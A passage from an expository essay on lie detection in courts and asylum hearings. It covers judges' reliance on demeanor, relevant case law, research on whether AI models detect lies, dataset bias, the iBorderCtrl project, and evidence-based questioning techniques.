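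Genuine and feigned remorse may look slightly different. In *Crocodile Tears* (2012), ten Brinke and colleagues filmed people describing things they had done wrong, once with genuine remorse and once with fake remorse. The fakers displayed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more. But a judge might not notice these differences, and they might not appear in a frightened defendant reading a statement his lawyer had helped him write. When Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues interviewed American judges for *So You're Sorry?* (2014), some judges took certain behavior as a sign of remorse, while others took the same behavior as a sign that remorse was lacking.

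Culture, illness and medication all affect how remorse looks. A defendant may keep his eyes down because he was raised to show respect that way, while the judge thinks he is avoiding her gaze. Schizophrenia can make a person's face and voice less expressive, Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and antipsychotic drugs can dull reactions. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the state had made a defendant take a heavy dose of an antipsychotic during the trial at which the jury sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreeing with the result, warned that medication could prevent a defendant from showing remorse or compassion, and that jurors deciding between life and death might hold this against him.

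A judge can check her impression of remorse against little except what the defendant did before the hearing, such as pleading guilty early or repaying the victim, and those facts are in the case file.

### How courts have responded

Some judges doubted that demeanor was a reliable guide to honesty long before they cited any experiments. In 1973 the English judge Mr Justice MacKenna admitted that he doubted his own ability to tell whether a hesitant witness was being careful or making something up. Lord Bingham, later the senior law lord, said in 1985 that judges who rely on demeanor usually attach importance to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm." He wondered how an English judge should interpret a foreign witness's anger at being accused of lying, since an honest man might take the accusation as an insult.

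Leggatt quoted both of them in *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), an asylum case in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. The tribunal had taken three months to decide, and the applicant's lawyer argued that the judge's impression of him would have faded by then. She also argued that immigration judges become expert at reading people from different cultures. Leggatt accepted that these judges learn useful things about other customs, but he thought it would be hubris for a judge to believe that seeing many Tamil witnesses had taught him to tell which ones were honest. He advised judges to consider instead whether the testimony is consistent with other evidence and with known or probable facts, and said that skillful cross-examination can expose inconsistencies.

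His judgment soon had practical effects. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, a post on the English family law blog suesspiciousminds, describes a case from later in 2018 in which a woman was due to testify that a father had abused her when she was a child. The father objected to screens or a video link, arguing that he and the court needed to see her demeanor. The judge followed Leggatt, noted that judicial training now urged caution about demeanor, and let her testify by video. In 2020, according to the New Law Journal, Mrs Justice Lieven considered whether to hold a family hearing remotely. She thought that a witness's demeanor might be easier to see in court but no more informative, and that some witnesses might be more truthful when the courtroom did not intimidate them.

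The Court of Appeal took a more traditional view of demeanor in *B-M (Children)* (2021). A family judge had found that a man sexually abused two of his partner's daughters over several years. He and the mother appealed, arguing that the judge had relied too much on the way one daughter gave evidence, which the judge had described as calm, quiet and compelling. Lord Justice Peter Jackson dismissed the appeals. The judge had also considered whether the girls' accounts stayed consistent and held up under long cross-examination, and whether the man had had the opportunity. Lord Justice Jackson agreed that no judge should normally decide credibility on demeanor alone. But he held that in family cases demeanor can show what sort of person a witness is, and that courts should take it into account when children give evidence. He hoped that lawyers who argued otherwise at length in conventional family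 cases would get "short shrift."

Jackson's best point is that abuse in the home often leaves no documents, so a judge who sets demeanor aside may have little other evidence. But a lack of better evidence does not make demeanor more reliable. His view that demeanor reveals a person's character also conflicts with the finding that some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. In the studies Leggatt describes, looking honest had more than twice the effect of telling the truth on whether observers believed a speaker.

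Jackson also reasoned that long experience of listening to children makes judges sensitive to signs that an allegation is sound or unsound. The evidence doesn't support this either. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola and colleagues, who found that adults, including professionals, are generally no better than chance at detecting children's lies.

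English judges therefore have authority for either approach. In his 2022 lecture, Leggatt compared two family court judgments from the same month, both about whether a father had injured his baby. One judge warned herself that it was unsafe to draw conclusions from demeanor. The other appeared to give substantial weight to her impression that the father was honest and "wholly believable." Leggatt argued that giving demeanor any weight is irrational, which slightly overstates the case because observers detect lies a little better than chance. But it is hard to see how a judge could limit a vivid impression to the tiny weight it deserves, and she would lose very little accuracy by ignoring it.

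Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so an appeal court can't tell how much demeanor influenced them. In *Handle with care*, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022) studied 863 mock jurors deliberating in 64 juries. The jurors considered sensible factors, such as whether other evidence supported an account, but they also treated how it was delivered as evidence of credibility.

In *Lyonel Manurewa Te Pou Taniwha v R* (2016), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered what judges should tell jurors about demeanor. A jury had convicted Taniwha of raping and assaulting his partner. She had become visibly upset in court when she saw a photograph of a towel that she said he had forced into her mouth, and the prosecutor asked the jury to treat her distress as genuine. Taniwha's lawyer argued that whenever credibility is in dispute, the judge should tell jurors that demeanor can't help them assess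 it.

The court refused to require a warning in every case. Justice Arnold, who gave its reasons, accepted that research finds demeanor of little or no help in detecting lies. But New Zealand's Evidence Act makes oral testimony the norm, partly on the assumption that jurors benefit from seeing witnesses. He also feared that jurors might take a warning as a hint that the judge disbelieved a particular witness. In this case, such a hint could have unfairly weakened strong evidence. When the woman mentioned the towel in a text message the next day, Taniwha replied that he wouldn't do that.

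Arnold added that a witness's manner can help jurors understand what the witness means. "No, I don't think so" may be a firm denial or an admission of doubt, depending on the tone. This is an advantage of hearing a witness over reading a transcript, though a sound recording would preserve much of it.

The court recommended that judges advise jurors at the start of any trial where credibility is likely to be a major issue, before the jurors have formed impressions and before anyone could think the advice was aimed at one witness. The judge would first list better tests than a witness's manner, such as whether an account is plausible, fits the documents and other testimony, and has stayed the same over time. She would then explain that nervous people may be truthful and confident people may lie, and that watching witnesses is not a good way to tell the difference.

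## Can AI models detect lies any better?

On written statements, AI models detect lies about as badly as people do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four LLMs to classify 700 statements from five published datasets as truthful or deceptive. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truthful statements and 45% of the lies, almost the same pattern that Bond and DePaulo found in people.

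Since 416 of the 700 statements were truthful, a program that always answered "truthful" would have scored 59%. The models still did slightly better than guessing, because random answers with the same share of "truthful" verdicts would have scored about 52%.

Markowitz and Levine mainly wanted to know whether a theory of deception would help models detect lies. They chose seven theories and built a searchable library of academic works for each. In half of the runs, they used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software found the six passages that best matched the statement and added them to the model's prompt. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. But the model's instructions summarized the theory even in the runs without passages, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have done with no theory.

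Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory. Truth bias varied much more, with the models classifying between 32% and 88% of statements as truthful. The table shows four of the seven theories, with people for comparison. The last column averages the two before it, so a model can't raise its score just by answering "truthful" more often.

| Judge | Truths recognized | Lies recognized | Average |
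|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models using details and complications | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Models using the verifiability approach | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Models using Ekman's theory of leaked emotion | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Models using truth-default theory | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 47% | 54% |

Truth-default theory holds that most people are honest and that others normally believe them. Models that followed it accepted nearly every statement. Levine, who developed the theory, took no part in building the libraries or calculating the results. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details somebody could check and that liars avoid them, and models that followed it rejected most statements. The two theories about detail did best, which fits the earlier finding that detail is one of the more useful cues, but 60% is still a poor score.

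For a court or agency, the change in bias matters more than the small change in accuracy. An asylum office using one of these models could disbelieve far more applicants just by rewriting the instructions, while hardly getting better at telling who was lying. Out of 100 truthful statements, the models rejected 61 under the verifiability approach and 11 under truth-default theory.

AI models were especially bad at recognizing honest denials. In one set of cheating interviews, models that followed the verifiability approach without retrieved passages classified only 24% of the truthful denials as truthful. A student who did not cheat has little to describe, so her answer may contain few details that anyone could check. An innocent defendant's denial often lacks checkable details for the same reason.

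The experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on text alone, without first showing them examples of truths and lies. None of the four was among the strongest models available in late 2026. Claude was more accurate than the other three, so a newer model might do even better.

### Audio and video

Text leaves out the trembling voice and wavering eyes that judges talk about, but a year earlier, Markowitz and Levine had shown recordings to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model tended to classify opinions about friends as truthful and interviews about cheating as lies. Telling it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

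*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly classified almost 80% of clips from real trials. The model was reading transcripts, and it reached that score only when the prompt included labeled examples chosen for their similarity to the clip. Without examples, it scored 68%. On laboratory recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked, its best score was 56%.

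Two video-language models did worse. They scored 51% and 52% on the trial clips using the pictures alone, and both scored about 64% when the researchers added the transcripts. The models missed much of what was on the screen. One described a woman as making minimal hand gestures when she was moving both hands in complex ways. Such models typically sample only a few frames from each second or each clip, so they may miss brief movements.

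Simpler neural networks, which the researchers trained on the clips themselves, reached 82% on the trials from pictures alone, but the same kind of network scored only 54% on the laboratory videos. The laboratory result weakens the apparent support for demeanor. Miah and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory had scripted their lies and could hide the signs, whereas lies in court were unrehearsed. That explanation seems unlikely, because witnesses usually have months to prepare.

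A newer system shows a similar gap. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a model that uses sound and video and scored 88% on the trial clips. It averaged 60% when trained on two other datasets and tested on a third. A court would always be in the second situation, because new witnesses would not be in the training data.

### The trial recordings

The high scores for courtroom lies come from one small dataset, which Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published in 2015. According to *Can lies be faked?* (2022), it was the only public video dataset of high-stakes lies, so researchers used it as their standard test. It contains 121 clips of fewer than 60 people, with 61 clips labeled deceptive and 60 truthful. The clips average 28 seconds, according to *SVC 2025* (2025), a paper on a lie-detection competition that used the dataset for training. The transcripts average 66 words.

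In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues), members of the original team explain how they chose the labels. If a trial ended in a conviction, they took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful ones from witnesses. They sometimes also took truthful clips of the same suspect answering questions about facts the police had verified. They counted testimony in favor of a guilty suspect as deceptive and statements by people the courts had exonerated as truthful.

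The team acknowledged that it is hard to know whether each clip contains a lie, so their later analysis classified people rather than clips and assumed the verdicts were correct. This doesn't solve the problem, because verdicts can be wrong, and a model would then be scored as correct for classifying an honest denial as a lie. A model trained on verdicts may partly be learning which people juries disbelieve.

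A model could also score well on these clips by picking up differences that have nothing to do with lying:

- Denials. Words such as "not," "no" and "never" were more common among the people labeled deceptive, while the truthful group used more of the language of past events. One sample truth is a victim's account of a robbery, and one sample lie is a man denying any part in a woman's disappearance. A model that learned to tell denials from stories would do well on the dataset and would be dangerous to an innocent defendant.

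- Sex. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, counted 76 clips of women, of which 64.5% were lies, and 45 clips of men, of which 26.7% were lies. Anyone who called every woman a liar and every man honest would be right about 68% of the time, which is as good as GPT-4o without examples.

- Identity. The 76 clips of women show only about 21 different women, so some of them appear several times. If one clip of a woman is in the training data and another is in the test, a model can recognize her and repeat the label. Şen and colleagues warn that two earlier studies, which reported 84% and 97%, appear to have allowed this.

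*Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* (Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes, 2022) tested how much the imbalance between the sexes could explain. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize a speaker's sex, then had it predict a lie for every woman and the truth for every man. Using one set of video measurements, it was right 64.6% of the time. A classifier trained on truths and lies was right only 57.4% of the time, although it did better on a second measure of performance. Classifiers trained on truths and lies also did better when they used facial expressions that people had coded by hand, so sex probably doesn't account for everything. But when the researchers tried leading methods on a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance.

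Some of these problems may affect the 80% that Miah and colleagues reported. They divided the clips into four groups, each with a balance of truths and lies, and took GPT-4o's examples from the three groups that did not contain the clip it was judging. This does not keep all of one person's clips in the same group, so the most similar example could come from the same witness and be labeled as a truth or a lie. When the researchers chose ten examples purely for similarity, only about half had the same label as the clip being judged, so the examples as a whole did not reveal the answer, although a single close match still could.

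Şen and colleagues were more careful, testing their system on each person only after training it on everybody else. Their fully automatic version classified 73% of people correctly, or 43 out of 59. Labeling everyone truthful would have been right for 35. Nearly all the improvement came from words, which scored 72% on their own. Automatic measurements of facial movement reached 62% at best, or about one person more than labeling everyone truthful.

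Their strongest evidence for demeanor comes from a version in which human coders recorded the facial displays. It scored 81% from the face alone and 83% with sound added. Perhaps the coders saw something the software didn't detect. But the network was trained on 32 facial features from only 59 people, so it could easily have found patterns that would not hold for anyone else.

The team also reported that the automatic system beat people, but the two practically tied: the system scored 72.9%, and three human raters who watched the clips with sound averaged 71.8%. The raters' scores are all multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests that they cover about 13 people rather than 59, and the raters agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. They did better with video than with transcripts (64%), but a sample this small can't outweigh the much larger body of research that found no such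 advantage.

### Lies in written text

Even if models can't yet use video well, they might still find signs of lying in language. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger tested this in German and English in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025). They had people write arguments for a statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its author did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. This separates lying from being wrong, which matters in court because an honest witness may be mistaken.

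The linguistic cues proposed in earlier research had almost no relation to lying in these arguments. Some cues weakly predicted lying in older datasets, but which cues did so varied by dataset. Models that did well on the older data, including LLMs, performed near chance on the new arguments. The LLMs tended to classify most of the arguments as truthful, and larger models had the same bias. The LLMs' explanations often gave factual correctness as a reason to think the author sincere.

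Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from the way researchers collected their data. The hotel reviews that Markowitz and Levine and others used are a plausible example. The genuine reviews came from travel websites, and paid participants wrote the fake ones. After training, a model can classify over 90% of these reviews correctly, but it may have learned to recognize people who write reviews for money.

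The new study doesn't prove that testimony is equally uninformative. The writers it examined were arguing for a claim, and a sincere argument need not contain personal memories. A witness describes events, so a true account may include details that an invented one lacks.

Some evidence suggests that trained AI models can detect lies better than people. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 meta-analysis by Riccardo Loconte and colleagues, which combined 3,653 trained models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. This is well above human performance, and the models covered many kinds of lie. But such models have to learn from statements already labeled as true or false. An asylum tribunal has no such collection, and a model trained on reviews or laboratory stories may not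 work on asylum claims. Pfründer and colleagues also found that rewording a statement can change a trained model's verdict while leaving the meaning much the same. A good lawyer or a chatbot might therefore help a liar avoid detection, and a translator might accidentally cause an honest applicant's statement to be classified as false.

### iBorderCtrl

The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million project to detect lies from travelers' faces. Before reaching the border, travelers from outside the EU would answer questions in front of a webcam at home, and software would estimate whether they were lying. The plans included pilot tests at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) reported that the trial ended in 2019.

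In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) examined how the lie detector worked. It used 38 features from each one-second piece of video, including blinks of the left eye, increases in facial redness, the direction of head movements and the speaker's sex. A neural network scored each piece, and the system averaged the scores for each answer.

The developers trained and tested the system on 32 people, 10 of them women, who played roles in a laboratory. They gave the liars false identities and short life stories, and had them pack a suitcase with a clear packet of soap powder that stood in for drugs. Everyone then answered 13 questions. The recordings produced 86,586 sets of measurements, but from only 32 people. The system correctly identified 74% of deceptive answers and 76% of truthful ones from people who were not in its training data.

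Those figures would be useful if they held up elsewhere. They give a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 1.2 for the average person. But if one traveler in 1,000 lied, the system would flag about 74 of the 100 liars among 100,000 travelers, along with 24,400 honest people. Only 0.3% of the people it flagged would be lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik made the same general objection to using lie detectors for mass screening, and doubted that the system would work in practice at all. Actors playing smugglers or honest travelers may not behave like real smugglers or frightened refugees.

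The public can't check how well iBorderCtrl worked, because much of the evidence is secret. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who opposed the project, sued for its documents in 2019. According to *iBorderCtrl*, his account of the case, a court granted partial access in December 2021. The EU had to release material on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. To protect commercial interests, it could withhold material on iBorderCtrl itself, including on false accusations and the risk of discrimination. Breyer received a large number of documents with many redactions. In September 2023 the European Court of Justice refused him full access, but held that only the tools and technologies developed in a project could stay secret.

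One of the documents was a communications plan, and somebody recovered its redacted passages. They show that the project's members expected that the law would have to change before anyone could use the lie detector at a border, and that they planned to approach politicians and officials to encourage that change. The European Commission had publicly described iBorderCtrl as research with no plan to deploy a working system.

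According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded in reply to his questions in Parliament that the project had not evaluated what proportion of people the system classified as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. The Commission said independent experts had confirmed the scientific assumptions, but it would not release their assessment.

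Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which decides benefit claims, spent three years and £2.4 million testing a voice-based lie detector and concluded that it was not useful.

### What this means for human judges

People and models probably both fail because the cues to lying are weak. By Hartwig and Bond's estimates, a machine could still use them somewhat better than people do. But a model would have to show this advantage on new people in conditions like those of a real hearing, with reliable evidence of who was lying, and none of these experiments did that.

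A model may well miss a bead of sweat that a judge would notice, but noticing it adds very little to her accuracy, so she can't defend her job on that basis. Judges read faces badly, but software has the same faces to work with, so a company can't use the judges' poor performance to argue that its software should take over. Replacing judges with a model could even make matters worse. Judges vary in how suspicious they are, whereas a single model in every hearing room would apply the same bias to every witness, and its score might look more scientific than a judge's hunch. Having a person adjust the score would help only if she could tell when it was wrong.

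A model can still help judge credibility in other ways. Markowitz and Levine point out that their task ruled out the two best ways to detect lies, evidence and confessions. Comparing a witness's story with his phone records doesn't depend on his manner, and neither does asking him to explain why they differ.

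## Does questioning a witness reveal more than watching one?

Simply talking to a speaker does not make people better at detecting his lies. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, people who talked to the speaker were right 52.3% of the time, and those who only watched the conversation were right 54.1%.

A few interview studies report accuracy of 85%, 98% and 100%, but the interviewers in those studies did more than chat. According to *Active Deception Detection*, merely interacting with a speaker or asking questions works about as well as watching passively. Accuracy can rise when the questions produce facts the interviewer can check, make liars answer differently from honest people, or encourage a liar to admit the truth. Questioning designed to draw out checkable information is called elicitation.

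Police officers don't necessarily learn on the job how to question people in ways that reveal lies. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, had 30 criminal investigators, who averaged almost 22 years in the police, question students who might have taken part in a mock drug deal. The investigators read a case file and chose their own questions. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, and did exactly as well when they watched a video of a colleague's interview.

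### Strategic use of evidence

Hartwig and her colleagues then tested a technique called strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer keeps back what she knows until the speaker has committed himself to an account. Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a burglary. The interviewer would proceed like this:

1. Before the interview, she looks in the file for facts that a guilty person would want to hide but an innocent one could explain. The sighting of the car is one.
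2. She asks the suspect to describe his day in his own words, and does not mention the car.
3. She asks specific questions around the hidden fact. Does he own a car? What does it look like? Did he use it that day, and where did he drive?
4. Only then does she tell him about the sighting and ask him to explain any conflict with his answers.

A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the sighting will often leave out the trip or deny it. An innocent suspect usually mentions the trip, because he thinks he has nothing to hide. If the interviewer began with the sighting, either man could say that he parked there to buy bread, which would fit the evidence.

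An interviewer can also reveal the evidence in stages. *Using large language model based AI suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man whose fingerprints are on a wine glass in a murder victim's villa. The interviewer might first say only that she has information placing him in the city, and mention the glass and the fingerprints later. A liar who adjusts his story at each stage contradicts himself, while one who sticks to it contradicts the evidence.

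Hartwig tested the timing of evidence disclosure with students who either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or handled the briefcase for an innocent reason, so the same fingerprints and witness reports pointed to both groups. Observers who watched the interviews were right about 61% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence at the end, but only about 43% of the time when the interviewer disclosed it at the start.

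The technique worked much better for people who had practiced it. Hartwig recruited 82 police trainees and gave half of them about three hours of training, none of it about how liars look or sound. Each trainee read a case file and interviewed one student about a similar mock theft. The trained group was right 85.4% of the time and the untrained group 56.1%. Trained interviewers tended to disbelieve suspects who contradicted the evidence, but untrained interviewers did not show this tendency.

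This result is far more useful than the 54% accuracy of people who judge by demeanor. The trained interviewers disbelieved 86% of the liars and 15% of the honest suspects, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, compared with about 1.2 for judgments of demeanor. If one witness in ten lied, about 39% of the people the interviewers called liars would be lying, compared with 12% for judgments of demeanor, so most of the people the interviewers accused would still be honest.

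The trained interviewers also seem to have done more than read the usual cues well. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) found that even statistical formulas combining several cues detect lies with only about 70% accuracy. The interviewers' questions gave them a further cue, because liars contradicted evidence they didn't know existed.

Honest suspects benefited from this as much as the interviewers did. Most (83%) expected the interviewer to believe them, and their most common plan was to tell the truth as it happened. Trained interviewers believed 85% of the honest suspects, while untrained interviewers believed only 57%.

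### Expert questioning

The highest scores come from interviews about cheating. Researchers invite people to play a trivia game with a partner who secretly works for the research team, so the team knows who cheated. The players decide for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. According to the National Communication Association, they may think that cheating in federally funded research could get them into serious trouble.

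In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 players and judged all of them correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews. They were US federal agents with experience of interrogation and the polygraph, according to ScienceBlog, and they could ask whatever they liked for between 3 and 17 minutes. They judged correctly in 87 of the 89 interviews.

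Students who watched the recordings also did well. On the first expert's interviews, 136 students scored 79%, and 34 students scored 94% on a random sample of the agents' interviews. So a judge may not need to be a gifted questioner herself if she can listen to someone who is.

But these figures don't show that the agents could tell when a determined liar was lying. About a third of cheaters in this kind of experiment confess, depending on how the interviewer asks, and judging a confession takes no skill. Getting a truthful confession is an achievement, but a court usually hears from people who have already decided to deny the allegation. Pressing harder for confessions may also produce false ones. The agents could also learn which questions worked as they questioned 18 players in turn about the same game, an opportunity judges rarely have.

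### When the interviewer has no evidence

An interviewer who has no evidence can still ask for details that somebody could check later. This uses the verifiability approach, which some of the AI models followed. A liar wants to give details that make his story convincing but avoid any that could expose him, so he may describe a café at length without naming anybody who saw him there or mentioning that he paid by card.

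The 2021 meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars did, by about half a standard deviation across 28 comparisons. If the numbers of details follow bell curves, the best possible cutoff would classify about 60% of statements correctly. The difference was larger for alibis but smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, as nearly every witness does.

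These studies mostly measure whether details could be checked, but a court can actually check them. If a witness says he paid by card at 8:40 and the bank has no record of it, the court learns much more from that than from the number of details in his story.

People may also do better if they ignore everything except how detailed an account is. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. In two of them, 338 people read students' accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Some of the students had actually been stealing an exam. Readers who judged honesty in whatever way they liked could not tell the true accounts from the false ones. When other readers rated only how detailed each account was, their average ratings classified 65% to 67% of the accounts correctly.

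Verschuere and colleagues also tried the method in live interviews. Four interviewers spoke to 44 people, scored each account from 0 to 10 for detail, and believed any account that scored at least 6. They were right about 21 of the 23 honest people and 14 of the 21 liars, or 79% overall, but the test had no comparison group. In the largest of the nine studies, 405 people judged transcripts. Those who used detail alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who also considered three other cues, such as admitting to gaps in memory.

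That advantage shrank when Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the experiment with 549 people. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, they reported 67% accuracy for detail alone and 64% for all four cues. People who used detail alone scored only 62% when they had no explicit rule for turning the detail score into a verdict. Detail is still a better guide than demeanor, but a judge gains little by ignoring other sensible cues.

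The method also assumes that honest speakers can and will give details about an event. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. Liars can supply more details once they know that a court counts them.

### How far to trust these results

The 85% for trained interviewers comes from 41 interviews, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. The experimenters staged the crime, a simple theft, and knew their evidence was accurate. The researchers who tested the technique were also developing it, and Pär Anders Granhag, who supervised Hartwig's thesis, is also an author of the 2026 study.

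Later work supports the basic idea more strongly than the exact figure. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. It also found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of the effects. In one experiment using a computer game, five police officers did no better than guessing when they withheld all the evidence until the end. When they revealed it piece by piece during the interview, they recognized 67% of the liars and 74% of the truth-tellers. The best moment to reveal evidence may therefore depend on the case. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training officers to adapt, because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones.

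The cognitive approach, a related method, has attracted more enthusiasm than the evidence supports. Interviewers make lying more mentally demanding, encourage people to say more and ask unexpected questions. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, reported 71% accuracy. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human observers and found 60% accuracy, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments. Observers who knew which cues to look for scored 76%, compared with 52% for the others. Mac Giolla and Luke remain optimistic, but warn that results vary widely between studies and that researchers have hardly tested what happens when liars know the method.

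Research on verbal cues also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a detail or a complication, and *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that this leaves researchers enough freedom to find effects that aren't real.

So I would not expect a trained tribunal to be right 85% of the time. But the argument for elicitation doesn't depend only on these scores. If a witness's answer contradicts a bank record, the witness can explain the contradiction, the other side can dispute it and an appeal court can read it. They can do little with a judge's impression of the witness's face.

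### Cross-examination

Lawyers have long claimed that cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, is the best way to discover the truth. It can work much like strategic use of evidence. A good cross-examiner gets the witness to commit to a claim, rules out innocent explanations and then presents evidence that contradicts the claim.

In modern litigation, however, the witness has often seen the letter, because courts generally require the parties to disclose important documents before trial. A liar can then build a story around them, as the guilty students could when the interviewer began with the evidence, and has months to do it. Some lawyers object to withholding evidence even in police interviews, because a suspect's lawyer can't advise him properly without knowing the case against him. Courts have good reasons to value fairness over surprise, but disclosure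 removes part of what made the technique work.

If a witness told the police where he was before he knew about the phone records, a lawyer can compare that account with the records at trial. Making him repeat his story is less useful. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) explains that liars deliberately repeat their earlier answers, so inconsistency between interviews doesn't normally indicate lying. Inconsistency becomes informative when the questions make repetition difficult.

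Cross-examiners also use tactics that the experiments don't support. Their job is to help a client win, so they may ask leading questions, cut off explanations or exaggerate trivial mistakes, all of which can make an honest witness look bad. The evidence supports asking witnesses about checkable facts and letting them explain any conflicts, which a judge or tribunal member can also do.

### An asylum applicant's journey

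Imagine an Ethiopian woman tells an asylum officer that she took a bus to the border, hid in a house for several days, crossed on foot at night and eventually reached Italy. According to the interpreter, she left home in August. The officer has a record showing that Italian police took her fingerprints in June.

He might begin by judging her manner. She speaks quietly, looks at the table and hesitates when she describes the house, so he concludes that she is lying. If he thought before the interview that there was a 30% chance that she would lie, and he reads people as well as the average observer, his conclusion should raise that estimate to only 34%.

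Or he could question her. He first lets her describe the whole journey, then asks where the bus stopped, how she paid, who else stayed in the house, whom she phoned that week and whether she still has the messages. He can compare her answers with bus routes, the messages and her cousin's account. Before mentioning the fingerprints, he also asks which countries she passed through and whether any officials took her details. She says the Italian police took her fingerprints, which fits the record, but the dates conflict.

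If such a conflict with the records were as good a sign of lying as the verdicts of Hartwig's trained interviewers, it would raise the chance that the applicant is lying from 30% to 71%. But those interviewers were questioning students about something that had just happened, and they disbelieved 15% of the honest ones. If 40% of honest applicants contradicted the records, the chance would be only 48%. An officer who ignored this difference could confidently reject many honest people.

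He therefore tells her about the June record and asks her to explain. It turns out she had said she left in "the eighth month," which begins in April in the Ethiopian calendar. The interpreter caused the contradiction by translating it as August.

Inconsistencies have many other innocent explanations. People who spend days in hiding lose track of dates, and memories change a little each time we recall them. An applicant who corrects an earlier mistake creates an inconsistency by being honest. Trauma can make inconsistencies worse. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice, and reported in 2002 that discrepancies between the two accounts were common, especially in peripheral details. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

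An honest witness may also lack checkable details. A woman who crossed a desert in a closed truck may not know the route, and the smugglers may have taken her phone. An officer who treats that lack as proof of lying would make the same mistake as the AI models that rejected most honest denials when they followed the verifiability approach.

Even a proven lie about the journey may not settle the case. She might hide her stay in Italy because she fears being sent back there, and still be telling the truth about why she fled Ethiopia. The officer needs to ask separately about why she fled.

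### Can an AI model ask the questions?

In strategic use of evidence, the interviewer finds the useful facts in a file, plans questions around them, withholds those facts and compares the answers with the evidence. None of these steps requires seeing the speaker's face. Current AI models can read long files and hold spoken conversations, so they could plausibly do much of this. The experienced investigators in Hartwig's thesis did little better than guessing when they chose their own questions. Judges therefore can't assume that they are good at elicitation or that a machine is incapable of it.

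The best evidence on AI interviewers comes from job applications. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and their transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

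This is strong evidence that an AI model can get useful information out of willing people. It doesn't show how well one would question somebody who is trying to deceive it, since the experiment measured offers, job starts and retention, not whether the applicants told the truth. Job applicants want to talk, and usually lose little if an interview goes badly. A torture survivor may not mention the most important fact in her case until she trusts the person asking. She may also be afraid of who will hear the recording. We can't assume she would tell an AI either more or less than she would tell a human.

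Li and colleagues instead built two AI suspects, one honest and one lying, for interviewers to practice on before questioning people playing suspects. Of the 78 interviewers, those who received instruction and AI practice judged the human suspects more accurately than those who received neither, but their advantage over those who received only instruction was not robust. The AI suspects also followed rules based on the theory's predictions of how liars and honest people answer, so trainees may learn to catch only the liars who fit those predictions.

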